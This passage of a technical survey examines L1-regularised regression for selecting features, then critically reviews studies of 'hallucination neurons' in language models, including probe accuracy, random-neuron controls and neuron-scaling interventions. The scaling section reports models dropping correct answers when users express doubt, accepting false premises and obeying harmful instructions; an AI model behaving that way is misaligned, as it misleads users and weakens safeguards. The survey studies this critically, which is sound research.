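If the outcome were an ordinary number, such as 2A plus noise, regressing B on A would give a coefficient of 0.89. The condition would hold, and the lasso could select A alone. With the yes-or-no label, cases where A is ±1 have a weight of 0.105, and cases where A is ±3 have a weight of only 0.0025. The regression therefore depends mostly on the cases where A is ±1, in which B is 2.24 times A. This raises the coefficient to 1.98, so the condition fails. Even with unlimited data, B enters L1 logistic regression before A, and no penalty level selects A alone.

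### Guarantees for the correct logistic model

Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-Dimensional Ising Model Selection Using ℓ1-Regularized Logistic Regression*, proved that the method can find the right support when every feature is either −1 or 1. One of their examples is a record of politicians' votes, where the aim is to find which colleagues' votes directly predict a given politician's vote. For S relevant features out of p, and n cases, the main requirements are:

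- No combination of the relevant features is close to redundant in the weighted data. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the relevant part of Q is at least some C > 0.
- For every irrelevant feature, the absolute values of the weighted regression coefficients add up to at most 1 − α, for some α > 0.
- The penalty level λ is at least (16(2 − α)/α)·√(log p / n).
- The number of cases exceeds a constant times S³ log p.

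They also limit how strongly the features correlate overall. With high probability, the fit then excludes every irrelevant feature and includes, with the right sign, every relevant one whose coefficient is at least (10/C)·√S·λ. The second requirement is stricter than the signed condition because it does not let positive and negative effects cancel, but it protects against decoys whatever the signs of the real effects.

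The theorem is more useful for showing how the required number of cases grows than for choosing λ. Doubling the number of relevant features multiplies that number by eight. With 348,160 binary features, as many as the hallucination study had neurons, and α = 0.5, the smallest permitted λ would make every coefficient zero unless there were more than about 29,000 cases. The constants come from the proof, and a much lower λ may work in practice.

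*On model selection consistency of regularized M-estimators* (Lee, Sun and Taylor, 2013) proves a more general result for smooth convex losses, including the logistic loss. It assumes the signed condition on Q and requires the loss to curve upwards by at least a fixed amount along the relevant features. The theorem gives λ a lower limit, set by the noise, and an upper limit, set by how quickly the curvature changes as the coefficients move. In linear regression the curvature is constant, so there is no upper limit. In logistic regression, a high λ shrinks the coefficients so far that the weights at the true coefficients no longer describe the fit. The condition can then hold at the true coefficients without guaranteeing that the first features to enter are relevant.

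Lee and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the condition fails and the noise term is symmetric, the estimate has at most a one-half chance of being both close to the true coefficients and free of irrelevant features. The limit on the linear lasso therefore also applies to logistic regression, with the weighted correlations in place of the ordinary ones.

### When the fitted link is wrong

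Nobody knows whether a language model's refusals follow a logistic curve. In a single-index model, the outcome depends on the features only through one weighted sum, whatever the link function. If the features are Gaussian, even ordinary least squares on the 0/1 labels recovers the weights in that sum up to a common factor.

To see why, let s be the true weighted sum, scaled to have variance 1, and let every feature have mean zero. Split each feature into x_j = a_j·s + r_j, where r_j is uncorrelated with s. For Gaussian features, uncorrelated parts are independent, so r_j contains no information about s or the label Y. The average product of the label and the feature is therefore

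E(Y·x_j) = a_j·E(Y·s) = a_j·c₀

The number c₀ = E(Y·s) is the same for every feature. If the outcome were s, the average product of feature j and the outcome would be a_j, so the link multiplies every feature's covariance with the outcome by c₀. Least squares depends only on these covariances and the correlations among the features, so it returns c₀ times the true coefficients.

The linear lasso and the Dantzig selector use the same information. If c₀ is positive and the data are unlimited, each method's path for the label is its path for s with λ and all the coefficients multiplied by c₀. The ranking therefore stays the same, including any mistakes. For example, a decoy that enters first for s also enters first for the yes-or-no label.

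The factor c₀ is the average slope of the link, about 0.40 for a hard threshold at zero and about 0.21 for the logistic curve with log-odds s. A smaller c₀ weakens the signal, so reaching the same ranking takes more data.

Neykov, Liu and Cai (2015), in *L1-Regularized Least Squares for Support Recovery of High Dimensional Single Index Models*, extended this result to finite samples. They assume Gaussian features whose ordinary correlations satisfy the stricter form of the irrepresentable condition, which uses absolute values. They also require that c₀ is not zero, that the relevant features are not close to redundant, and that the smallest real effect is large enough. If n is also a large enough multiple of S log(p − S), the lasso finds the signed support (the set of relevant features and the direction of each effect) with probability approaching 1. If c₀ is negative, every direction is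 reversed.

This covers labels from a logistic model, because c₀ is nonzero whenever the probability of a yes always rises with the weighted sum. Neykov and colleagues also proved that the sample size is close to the smallest possible for a class of models with steadily rising links. With fewer samples than some constant multiple of S log(p − S), every method gets the support wrong at least half the time.

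Researchers more often fit a logistic regression to labels generated by some other link function. Kubkowski and Mielniczuk (2019), in *Selection consistency of Lasso-based procedures for misspecified high-dimensional binary model*, show that the fit then approximates a "pseudo-true" set of coefficients, the one with the lowest expected loss. The pseudo-true coefficients are proportional to the true ones if the average of every feature, given s, is a linear function of s. Gaussian features satisfy this condition, as do features with a multivariate t-distribution, which has heavier tails.

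Kubkowski and Mielniczuk also proved that, with enough data and a suitably low λ, ranking features by absolute lasso coefficient never puts one whose pseudo-true coefficient is zero above one whose pseudo-true coefficient is nonzero. This doesn't require the irrepresentable condition, for the same reason that a cut-off on coefficient size can remove decoys in linear regression. But if the linearity condition fails, a feature with no effect on the decision can have a nonzero pseudo-true coefficient and so count as relevant.

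The simulations in *Prediction and Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Misspecified Binary Classification* (Furmańczyk and Rejchel, 2020) suggest that, with Gaussian features, using the wrong link matters less than having too little data. Ten features had effects of 1 or −1, and every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5. The labels followed either a logistic curve or an arctangent curve, which approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly. The researchers fitted a linear and a logistic lasso, choosing λ by cross-validation. They counted how many of the ten relevant features each fit selected, and how many had larger coefficients than every irrelevant feature.

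| True link | Cases | Features | Selected: linear fit | Selected: logistic fit | Above all irrelevant: linear fit | Above all irrelevant: logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 100 | 100 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Logistic | 350 | 1,225 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Logistic | 600 | 3,600 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Arctangent | 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Arctangent | 350 | 1,225 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
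| Arctangent | 600 | 3,600 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The linear and logistic fits perform almost equally well in every row, even when the logistic model is correct. Ranking the features is much harder than selecting them. With 350 cases and a true logistic link, the logistic fit selects 9.5 of the ten relevant features on average, but only 6.3 of them rank above every irrelevant one.

### Links that rise and then fall

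The argument for Gaussian features fails if c₀ is zero. Suppose a monitor flags a response when a weighted sum of activations, s, is unusually far from its average in either direction. High and low values of s are then equally likely to be flagged, so E(Y·s) = 0, and every feature has zero correlation with the label, however strongly it affects the sum.

Neykov and colleagues suggest transforming the outcome in such cases, and prove that a useful transformation exists exactly when the average of s differs between values of the outcome. This can help when the outcome is an ordinary number, but not when it is a yes-or-no label, because any transformation of two values only shifts and rescales them. For a yes-or-no label, one has to transform the features instead, for example by adding their squares and products to the candidates.

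### Features that are not Gaussian

Word indicators and SAE features are far from Gaussian. For such features, the wrong link function can change the ranking even with unlimited data and no penalty.

In the earlier example with features A and B, the label depends only on A. An unpenalised logistic regression gives A a coefficient of 2 and B a coefficient of 0, but an unpenalised linear regression on the same labels gives A 0.06 and B 0.14. The probability of "harmful" rises steeply near zero and then levels off. A straight line in A cannot follow that shape, but adding B, which jumps at zero and is otherwise flat, corrects the error. B ranks first because it compensates for the wrong link. A logistic regression can misrank features in the same way if the true link is not logistic.

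Furmańczyk and Rejchel cite an argument that the linearity condition is not restrictive when there are many features. This argument is little help when a decision depends on only a few of them, because adding thousands of unrelated features to the example would leave B's relation to A just as nonlinear.

With binary features, some real effects never change the label. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each −1 or 1, and the label is yes whenever x₁ + 0.5x₂ is positive. The sum always has the same sign as x₁, so coefficients of (1, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1, −0.5) produce identical labels. *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (2011) notes this kind of failure for simple discrete features, and no amount of data can resolve it. With Gaussian features, x₁ would sometimes be close enough to zero for x₂ to decide the label.

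According to *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements* (2012), the simple counterexamples involve extremely sparse coefficients, the kind the lasso is designed to find. Randomness in the labels helps because, under a logistic model, x₂ would change the probability of a yes, and enough cases would reveal its effect. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt has no such randomness.

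Some methods allow for non-Gaussian features. The estimator in *On Stein's Identity and Near-Optimal Estimation in High-dimensional Index Models* (2017) works for a class of unknown links, but it requires knowing the features' distribution in advance. As with knockoffs, unlabelled prompts can help estimate that distribution, but estimating it for hundreds of thousands of features is itself a hard problem.

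### Decisions that depend on several sums

A model might refuse a prompt if it looks dangerous or if it looks illegal, and judge each using a separate weighted sum of its features. For Gaussian features, the least-squares coefficients are then the two sets of weights added together, each multiplied by the average slope of the outcome with respect to its own sum. A feature that raises one sum and lowers the other can therefore get a coefficient of zero.

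Suppose the two sums are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the label is yes if either exceeds a threshold. The label is then yes exactly when x₁ + |x₂| exceeds the threshold, so a large positive or negative x₂ makes a yes more likely. But the positive and negative effects cancel, so x₂ has no correlation with the label and gets a coefficient of zero, which would leave only x₁ in the ranking.

Exclusive-or is a more extreme case, in which every relevant feature disappears. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and researchers label each answer true or false. One neuron is on when the model answers yes, and another is on when the correct answer is yes. The model's answer is false exactly when one of the two neurons is on and the other is off. Suppose all four combinations are equally common:

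| Model answers yes | Correct answer is yes | Answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two neurons together determine the label, but neither predicts it alone, because half the answers are false whether that neuron is on or off. Each neuron therefore has zero correlation with the label. The lasso selects neither at any positive λ, because with all coefficients at zero, the residual correlations are also zero, which satisfies its conditions for a minimum. The Dantzig selector also selects neither, since zero coefficients meet its constraint and have the smallest possible L1 norm. The logistic versions select neither as well, and fit a probability of 0.5 to every case.

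In a finite sample, both neurons would correlate slightly with the label by chance, but so would every irrelevant neuron. With thousands of candidates, some irrelevant neuron would almost certainly rank first.

If the combinations are not balanced, the neurons do get coefficients, but their signs depend on the dataset. Suppose the correct answer is yes for 80 per cent of the questions, and the model's answers are unrelated to the correct ones. Then 20 per cent of its yes answers are false, compared with 80 per cent of its no answers, so the first neuron seems to indicate truth. If the correct answer is yes for 20 per cent of the questions instead, the same neuron seems to indicate falsehood.

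Adding the product of the two neurons as a candidate feature solves the problem, because the label is a linear function of the neurons and their product. But 348,160 neurons form about 61 billion pairs, far too many to include without narrowing them down first. The network may also compute the comparison itself, with a later-layer neuron that is on whenever the two disagree. A sparse regression could then select that later neuron but would still leave out the two it is computed from.

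### Separation

If some weighted sum of the features is positive for every yes and negative for every no, the labels are completely separated. Unpenalised logistic regression then has no solution, because scaling up that sum's coefficients always moves every fitted probability closer to its label. Candès and Sur (2018) explain in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that a solution exists only if the labels overlap, meaning that every nonzero weighted sum puts at least one case on the wrong side.

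With enough features, the two classes can be separated even if the features have nothing to do with the labels. If the labels are coin flips, a result by Thomas Cover implies that the classes in a large sample are almost certain to be separated when there are more than half as many features as cases, and almost certain to overlap when there are fewer. Candès and Sur derived the threshold for Gaussian features that do predict the label. It falls as the features become more predictive or the labels more uneven. When 90 per cent of the labels are yes and the features are irrelevant, the threshold is 0.255 features per case. In simulations with 4,000 cases, the classes always overlapped below 0.24 and never above 0.28.

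*The existence of maximum likelihood estimate in high-dimensional binary response generalized linear models* (2019) extends the result to many other link functions and to features with elliptical distributions, which include the Gaussian, so changing the link does not solve the problem. The hallucination study collected at most 20,000 responses, so it had at least 17 features per response. Separating so few responses with so many features is almost no evidence about whether any neuron tracks hallucination.

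An L1 penalty makes the coefficients finite, but their size depends on the penalty strength λ. Suppose a single feature is 1 for every yes and −1 for every no. With the loss averaged over cases, L1 logistic regression without an intercept gives it a coefficient of log((1 − λ)/λ) for λ below 0.5. This is 2.2 at λ = 0.1, 4.6 at 0.01 and 6.9 at 0.001. The coefficient changes even though the labels stay the same, so it can't be read as a measured effect on the odds.

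The ranking can also depend on λ. Suppose a dataset has two standardised features, C and D, and equal numbers of yes and no labels. C always has the right sign, positive for yes and negative for no, but its size is 0.2 in half the cases and 1.4 in the rest. D always has size 1 and has the right sign in 95 per cent of cases, a rate that is the same for both sizes of C.

D has the stronger correlation with the label, so it enters first, at λ = 0.45, and is the only selected feature until λ falls to 0.27. D's coefficient stays larger than C's until λ reaches about 0.04. Below that, C ranks first, because only C can separate the cases that D gets wrong. At λ = 0.001, C's coefficient is about 19 and D's is about 1.3. As λ approaches zero, C's coefficient grows without limit, while D's stays close to 1.3.

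### What cross-validation can decide

Cross-validation can help to choose between those two rankings. If C's perfect record holds on new cases, held-out predictions will be more accurate at a low λ, where C comes first. If C is one of thousands of candidates and separated the training cases by luck, they will be more accurate at a higher λ. The training fit can't distinguish these possibilities, because larger coefficients always improve the fit to a separated training set.

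James and Radchenko call cross-validation a natural choice when prediction is the goal, but say its use is less clear when the coefficients themselves are of interest. Furmańczyk and Rejchel chose λ by cross-validation for every simulation in the table, including those where fewer than half of the relevant features ranked above all the irrelevant ones. In the balanced exclusive-or example, the two relevant neurons get zero coefficients at every λ, so cross-validation cannot select them.

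Kubkowski and Mielniczuk use the lasso only to order the features. They refit the model without a penalty on the top feature, then the top two, and so on, and choose the set with the lowest total loss plus a fixed amount for each feature. Irrelevant features are less likely to stay in if that amount grows with the number of cases and candidate features. They repeat this over a range of lasso penalty levels and compare all the resulting sets, so the final list doesn't depend on a single λ. However, if a short list separates the cases perfectly, its unpenalised coefficients diverge and can't be used to rank its features.

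## Sparse probes on neurons: the case of hallucination neurons

Researchers ranked neurons by probe weights for years before anyone used this method to study hallucination. Much of the early work concerned grammar, and it exposed two problems that recur in the hallucination studies. A probe that classifies well can make a poor ranking of neurons look good, and the neurons that best predict a property are not necessarily the ones the model uses.

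### Ranking neurons before 2025

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, describe the usual way to rank neurons and test the ranking. A researcher trains a probe to predict a property such as a word's tense, uses it to rank the neurons (for example by the size of their weights), and retrains it on only the top k. If accuracy stays high, the researcher concludes that the ranking is good. Antverg and Belinkov object that accuracy also depends on the probe.

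To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings of the 768 neurons at each of several layers of M-BERT, a small multilingual language model. The first ranked neurons by their absolute weights in a linear probe. The second was the order in which neurons were added, one at a time, to a probe that assumes Gaussian activations. The third used no probe and was based on how much each neuron's average activation differed between labels. They then tested the linear and Gaussian probes with each ranking, its reverse and a random order, for 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In about half of these, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking. With only a few neurons, the linear probe did better on those chosen by the Gaussian method than on those chosen by its own weights. Two rankings can therefore be compared fairly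 only by using the same probe for both.

They also tested whether the model used the top neurons. Setting neurons to zero had little effect. In an early layer, they could do this to about 400 of the 768 neurons without changing the model's errors. Shifting neurons towards their average for a different label had a larger effect. When they shifted 50 neurons for Spanish gender, 49 per cent of the model's predictions were wrong, and 37 per cent had the right word in the wrong gender. When they set the same 50 to zero, only 1 per cent were wrong.

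The ranking by difference in averages usually had the largest effect in these interventions, although it usually did worse than the other two in the probing tests. The intervention design favours this ranking, because each shift is proportional to the difference in averages, so the neurons at the top of the ranking get the largest shifts. Still, the result shows that success in probing does not guarantee success in an intervention.

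In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied k-sparse probes, which give nonzero weights to at most k neurons. They tested several ways to choose the k neurons for more than 100 properties, such as the programming language of a file, in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the probe finds.

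| Method of choosing neurons | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Largest difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest weights in L1 logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the best set, stopped after a minute | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Ranking neurons by L1 weight gave the best set of eight, but ranking them by difference in averages was much faster and gave a slightly better single neuron. Eight random neurons scored 0.755, so a selected set's score means little unless it is compared with the score of a random set of the same size.

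Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a neuron that responds to false statements but did not find one. Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until it reached 90 per cent with about 1,024 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that even this larger probe was detecting unexpected endings rather than falsehood. But they used ready-made true and false statements, so a few neurons might still track the false answers that a model writes itself.

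### How well the selected neurons predict hallucination

Gao and colleagues claimed in December 2025 that a few neurons do. For each of six models, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. GPT-4o marked the words that stated each answer, and L1 logistic regression selected neurons by their contributions at those words and elsewhere in the response. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, which make the label "hallucinated" more likely as their contribution grows. (Their printed formula gives the label 1 to true answers, but the text makes clear that it belongs to false ones. Anyone who followed the formula would select the wrong neurons.)

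The selected neurons, which Gao and colleagues call H-Neurons, made up between 0.001 and 0.035 per cent of the total. There were about 160 in Mistral 7B and about nine in Llama 3.1 8B. With so many neurons to choose from, separating the training responses would prove little, so they tested the probes on new ones. They used one response per question and equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would be right half the time. They compared each probe with one trained on the same number of random neurons. The table gives the percentage of responses that each probe classified correctly.

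| Model | Trivia: selected | Trivia: random | Biomedical: selected | Biomedical: random | Fabricated: selected | Fabricated: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 | 61.7 | 75.5 | 59.4 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 | 61.1 | 69.5 | 52.8 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 65.2 | 72.0 | 61.8 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
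| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 56.1 | 66.0 | 52.9 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 68.4 | 74.3 | 66.9 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

The selected neurons did better on trivia by 14 to 20 percentage points in every model. They also did better on biomedical questions, although the probes were trained only on general trivia. The same probes worked on the base models, which have had no instruction training, so the signal appears to arise before that stage.

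The results for fabricated questions, which ask about things that do not exist, are harder to interpret. For Llama 3.1 8B, the selected neurons did worse than both random neurons and guessing, although Gao and colleagues write that the selected neurons beat random ones in every setting. In Mistral 7B, random neurons reached 80.9 per cent. The faithful response to such a question is to decline to answer, so the probes may partly be distinguishing answers from refusals, which many neurons could do.

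Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection in September 2026 on Gemma 3 4B and its medical counterpart, MedGemma 4B. They used three sets of questions: TriviaQA (trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions that people asked on the web). On Gemma, the AUROC was 0.811 for trivia, 0.974 for biomedicine and 0.628 for web questions. On MedGemma, it was 0.735, 0.955 and 0.612. Each selection contained two to nine neurons, whereas Gao and colleagues had selected about 35 in Gemma 3 4B.

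The prediction result therefore replicates, though only weakly for web questions. Cavus and colleagues say that some of their gaps exceed those in the original study, but the two studies calculate the gap differently, so the figures are not comparable. Cavus and colleagues use AUROC minus 0.5, while Gao and colleagues use accuracy minus the accuracy of random neurons.

Cavus and colleagues also tested each Gemma probe on the other question sets. The trivia probe reached 0.868 on biomedical answers, higher than on trivia, but the biomedical probe reached only 0.626 on trivia. With the threshold from its own training data, the biomedical probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false answers) of 0.502 on trivia, no better than guessing. Anyone using the probe to flag false answers would have to set a new threshold for each kind of question.

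Transfer was much worse when the tasks differed more. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained L1 probes on six domains (general trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code) in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7 in each direction. Some transfers were far below chance. In one model, a probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, so it usually gave the correct answer the higher hallucination score.

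Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains have different hallucination mechanisms, but their tasks allow a simpler explanation. The finance task asks for the sentiment of a sentence, and the code task asks whether a program has a security flaw. Any wrong answer counts as a hallucination, even though the model has invented nothing. As in the exclusive-or example, a neuron that tracks the answer "yes" could then predict errors on one task and correct answers on another, depending on which way the model tends to err. This could produce both the high scores within a domain and the reversals between domains. Some test sets were also small, with as few as 26 cases.

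These studies support the claim that a few neurons predict false answers to short factual questions, including some questions from a different source than the training data, but not the claim that these neurons detect hallucinations in general.

### Whether other neurons would do as well

To test whether the selected neurons are the only ones that would do, Cavus and colleagues proposed five diagnostics. Three of them examine the selection within one dataset:

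| Diagnostic | Warning level | Trivia | Biomedical | Web questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons that correlate above 0.7, in either direction, with an unselected one | Above about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average Jaccard similarity between lists from five resamples | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top under an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

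The trivia column comes from a second run that selected ten neurons instead of nine. The other two diagnostics compare the lists of selected neurons across datasets and models, and test the effect of changing those neurons against a random control.

Every result in the table is past its warning level. Cavus and colleagues describe these levels as practical guidelines, and each diagnostic has its own limits.

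Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a strongly correlated partner outside the list. But two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variance, so the partner may predict the label much less well. Each neuron has about 348,000 possible partners, so a randomly chosen neuron might often have a strongly correlated one too. If so, the result would reflect the network more than the selection. Cavus and colleagues do not compare the selected neurons with random ones. Checking pairs also misses decoys that are weakly correlated with several relevant neurons.

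For the resampling test, Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe to five new training sets, each drawn with replacement from the original cases. If the lists stayed the same length, a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 means that two lists of ten shared about six neurons. That is far more overlap than expected by chance, but many of the selected neurons still changed between lists.

The warning level of 0.7 is much stricter for short lists. If two lists of four differ by one neuron, their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6, which counts as a warning. Two lists of ten that differ by one neuron have a similarity of 9/11, or 0.82. Five resamples are also too few to rank individual neurons by selection frequency, which could only take the values 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. Vaddi and Vaddi refitted their probes with different random seeds and found comparable stability, with an average similarity of 0.467. The selection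 also depended on the prompt. When they asked one model to think step by step, the number of neurons selected for trivia fell from 131 to 55.

The L2 penalty is the elastic net's squared penalty used alone, so it spreads weight across similar neurons. Only one of the ten trivia neurons was also in the top ten under L2. We would expect this if the L1 fit chose representatives from groups of similar neurons. The L2 ranking isn't necessarily correct, though, because dividing weight among a large group of useful neurons can move them all down the list. The overlap also doesn't distinguish a neuron that falls to eleventh place from one that falls to last.

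The lists for different datasets overlapped only partly. For Gemma, the trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, the trivia and web lists shared one, and the biomedical and web lists shared none. Cavus and colleagues call an overlap of even one neuron significant, because two random draws from 348,160 neurons would almost never share any. This is a very weak standard, because any neuron that broadly tracks difficult questions could appear on several lists, whether or not it has a role in hallucination.

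The web and biomedical probes had no neurons in common, yet the web probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on biomedical answers, compared with 0.969 for the biomedical probe. A completely different set of neurons therefore still carried much of the signal.

A more direct test compares selected neurons with random ones from the same layers. Random neurons from the whole network are too weak a control if hallucination is easier to read from some layers than others. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, ran this comparison on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by a difference in averages between true and false answers, not by L1 weights, and read them at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. They then trained new probes on the top 4 to 256 neurons, using two other question datasets. For each set of top neurons, they drew 250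 random sets that matched its number of neurons in each layer.

On trivia, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model and at every list length, with the largest margin for the shortest list. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the selected neurons never beat the random average in one model. In the other two, they did so only for lists of up to 64 and 128 neurons, respectively.

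With several thousand neurons, random sets drawn from the whole network did slightly better on average than the selected ones, even on the data used for the ranking. In Mistral, for example, the AUROC was 0.829 for random neurons and 0.825 for selected ones. The lowest-ranked neurons scored close to 0.5, so the signal is widespread but not present in every neuron. Near-duplicates could explain why selection stops helping, since a ranking that scores neurons one at a time can fill a long list with them, while a random set is more varied.

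In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B. In each model's best layer, selected neurons clearly outperformed random ones only in sets smaller than about 50. Selected and random sets performed about equally from around 300 neurons, and random sets of 500 scored at most 0.007 below the best probe.

Part of this result comes from pooling four sets of medical questions with very different error rates. One of the medical models, PMC-LLaMA, got 75 per cent of the questions from a US medical exam wrong, but only 7 per cent of a set of automatically generated questions. The published counts imply that a score based only on which set a question came from would reach an AUROC of 0.76 for this model, close to the probe's 0.77. Random neurons may therefore do well mainly because many neurons respond differently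 to the different question sets. Llama 3.1 8B provides better evidence, since a score based only on the question set would reach just 0.67 for that model, while the best probe scored 0.863 and 500 random neurons scored 0.859.

Vankadaru and colleagues also measured the same neurons in two ways, by part of the raw activation and by the relative contribution that Gao and colleagues used. The best AUROC was almost the same for both measures, but the two lists of the top 50 neurons had only one to four neurons in common, depending on the model. Changing the measure would therefore produce a detector that is about as good but an almost entirely different set of "hallucination neurons".

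Their own L1 probe kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, or roughly 15 to 27 per cent of a single layer. This shows that L1 does not inherently select only a handful of neurons. It does not directly contradict the very short lists in the other studies, because the count depends on the penalty and the amount of data, and they had about 21,000 answers per model.

Gao and colleagues reported an advantage over random neurons, which is compatible with all this. They used between about nine and a few hundred neurons, and selection helps most when few neurons are chosen. Their result shows that L1 regression can find an efficient small set, but the later studies are strong evidence that many such sets exist. None of these studies checked this further by deleting the selected neurons and refitting the probe.

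### Whether changing the neurons changes the answers

Gao and colleagues tested what the hallucination neurons do by multiplying their activations by a factor from 0 to 3, where 0 turns the neurons off and 1 leaves them unchanged. The researchers expected the neurons to control "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model invents an answer for the same reason it accepts a harmful request.

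They measured four kinds of compliance: accepting a false premise, following false information in the prompt, abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it, and obeying a harmful instruction. Compliance generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and about 2.4 in the three larger ones. The rise was not always steady. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, the tendency to abandon correct answers first rose and then fell.

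Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons causally control over-compliance, but they report no comparison with random neurons for these experiments. Tripling any set of activations could disturb a model enough to weaken its refusals or its resistance to false premises. One of the four tests is also a doubtful measure of over-compliance, since the model is given false information and asked to answer from it. Most importantly, they did not test whether turning the neurons off makes ordinary factual answers more accurate.

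Cavus and colleagues did test this, and included random neurons from the same layers. They used 500 questions and five random seeds for each condition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No change | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Selected neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6 | 47.2 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 50.4 | 46.7 |

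The paper reports that turning off the selected neurons had a significant effect beyond that of turning off random neurons, but its significance test does not show this. It used McNemar's test, which compares how many answers change from right to wrong with how many change from wrong to right. The test compared turning off the selected neurons with changing nothing, and the p-values were below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma. But turning off random neurons also changed accuracy. On trivia, Gemma lost 2.4 points with the selected neurons off and 1.4 points with random neurons off. In MedGemma, turning off random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as turning off the selected ones, though in the opposite direction. Testing the causal claim would require comparing the selected neurons with the random ones directly.

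The direction of the effect also doesn't fit the name "hallucination neurons". If the neurons caused false answers, turning them off should have made the models more accurate, but both models became less accurate. Doubling the neurons lowered accuracy too, which looks more like general disruption. The original theory could still hold if the neurons promote compliance, because turning them off could then lead to more refusals, which Cavus and colleagues count as incorrect. Counting refusals and false answers separately would settle this. Cavus and colleagues also did not check whether the changes damaged the models' other abilities, and they list this as the most important check for later work.

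Two other studies found no reliable effect. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the selected neurons in three models and tested each on 200 new questions per domain. Turning the neurons off raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points and tripling them lowered it by 0.06, but neither change was statistically significant. Scaling random neurons also had almost no effect.

Vankadaru and colleagues steered the activations of one layer in each of their four models. Steering the selected neurons moved the output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference included zero. After they corrected for multiple tests, steering the selected neurons had no significant advantage in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Stronger steering did not make answers reliably more or less accurate. Some comparisons included fewer than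 50 hallucinated answers, too few to detect a modest effect, but the larger ones showed no advantage for the selected neurons either.

The evidence that these neurons control factual accuracy is therefore weak. It consists of the small changes that Cavus and colleagues found, which they did not test against their own random control. An effect on compliance is more plausible, because Gao and colleagues saw it in several models and on several tests. Confirming it would require repeating those tests with random neurons from the same layers, scaled by the same factors.

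## Neurons or sparse-autoencoder features as the candidates

The hallucination studies all ranked neurons, and a sparse regression can rank only the candidates it is given. If a model represents danger as a combination of several thousand neurons, no short list of neurons will capture it well, but an SAE might have a single feature for it. However, researchers have to train the SAE first, and a second training run can produce different candidates.

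### Why SAE features might suit the lasso

Few SAE features are active at once. A common design, the TopK SAE, keeps the k largest feature values at each token and sets the rest to zero. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used k = 64 and 16,384 features for OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, so at most 0.4 per cent of the features were active on any token. Features that are rarely active together tend to have low correlations, which makes it easier for the lasso to select the right ones.

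Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found low correlations even between features with similar decoder directions. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small research model, the median correlation between the activations of a feature and its nearest neighbour was at most 0.03. By contrast, most of the hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected had a correlation above 0.7 with some unselected neuron. The comparison is rough, because the neighbour with the most similar direction isn't necessarily the most correlated feature. Probes also often use each feature's largest value over a whole text, and features that never activate on the same token may still often activate in the same text.

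Some correlation is unavoidable if one feature is a special case of another. If a feature for weapons is active on 4 per cent of tokens, and a feature for explosives is active on a quarter of those tokens and no others, their correlation is 0.49.

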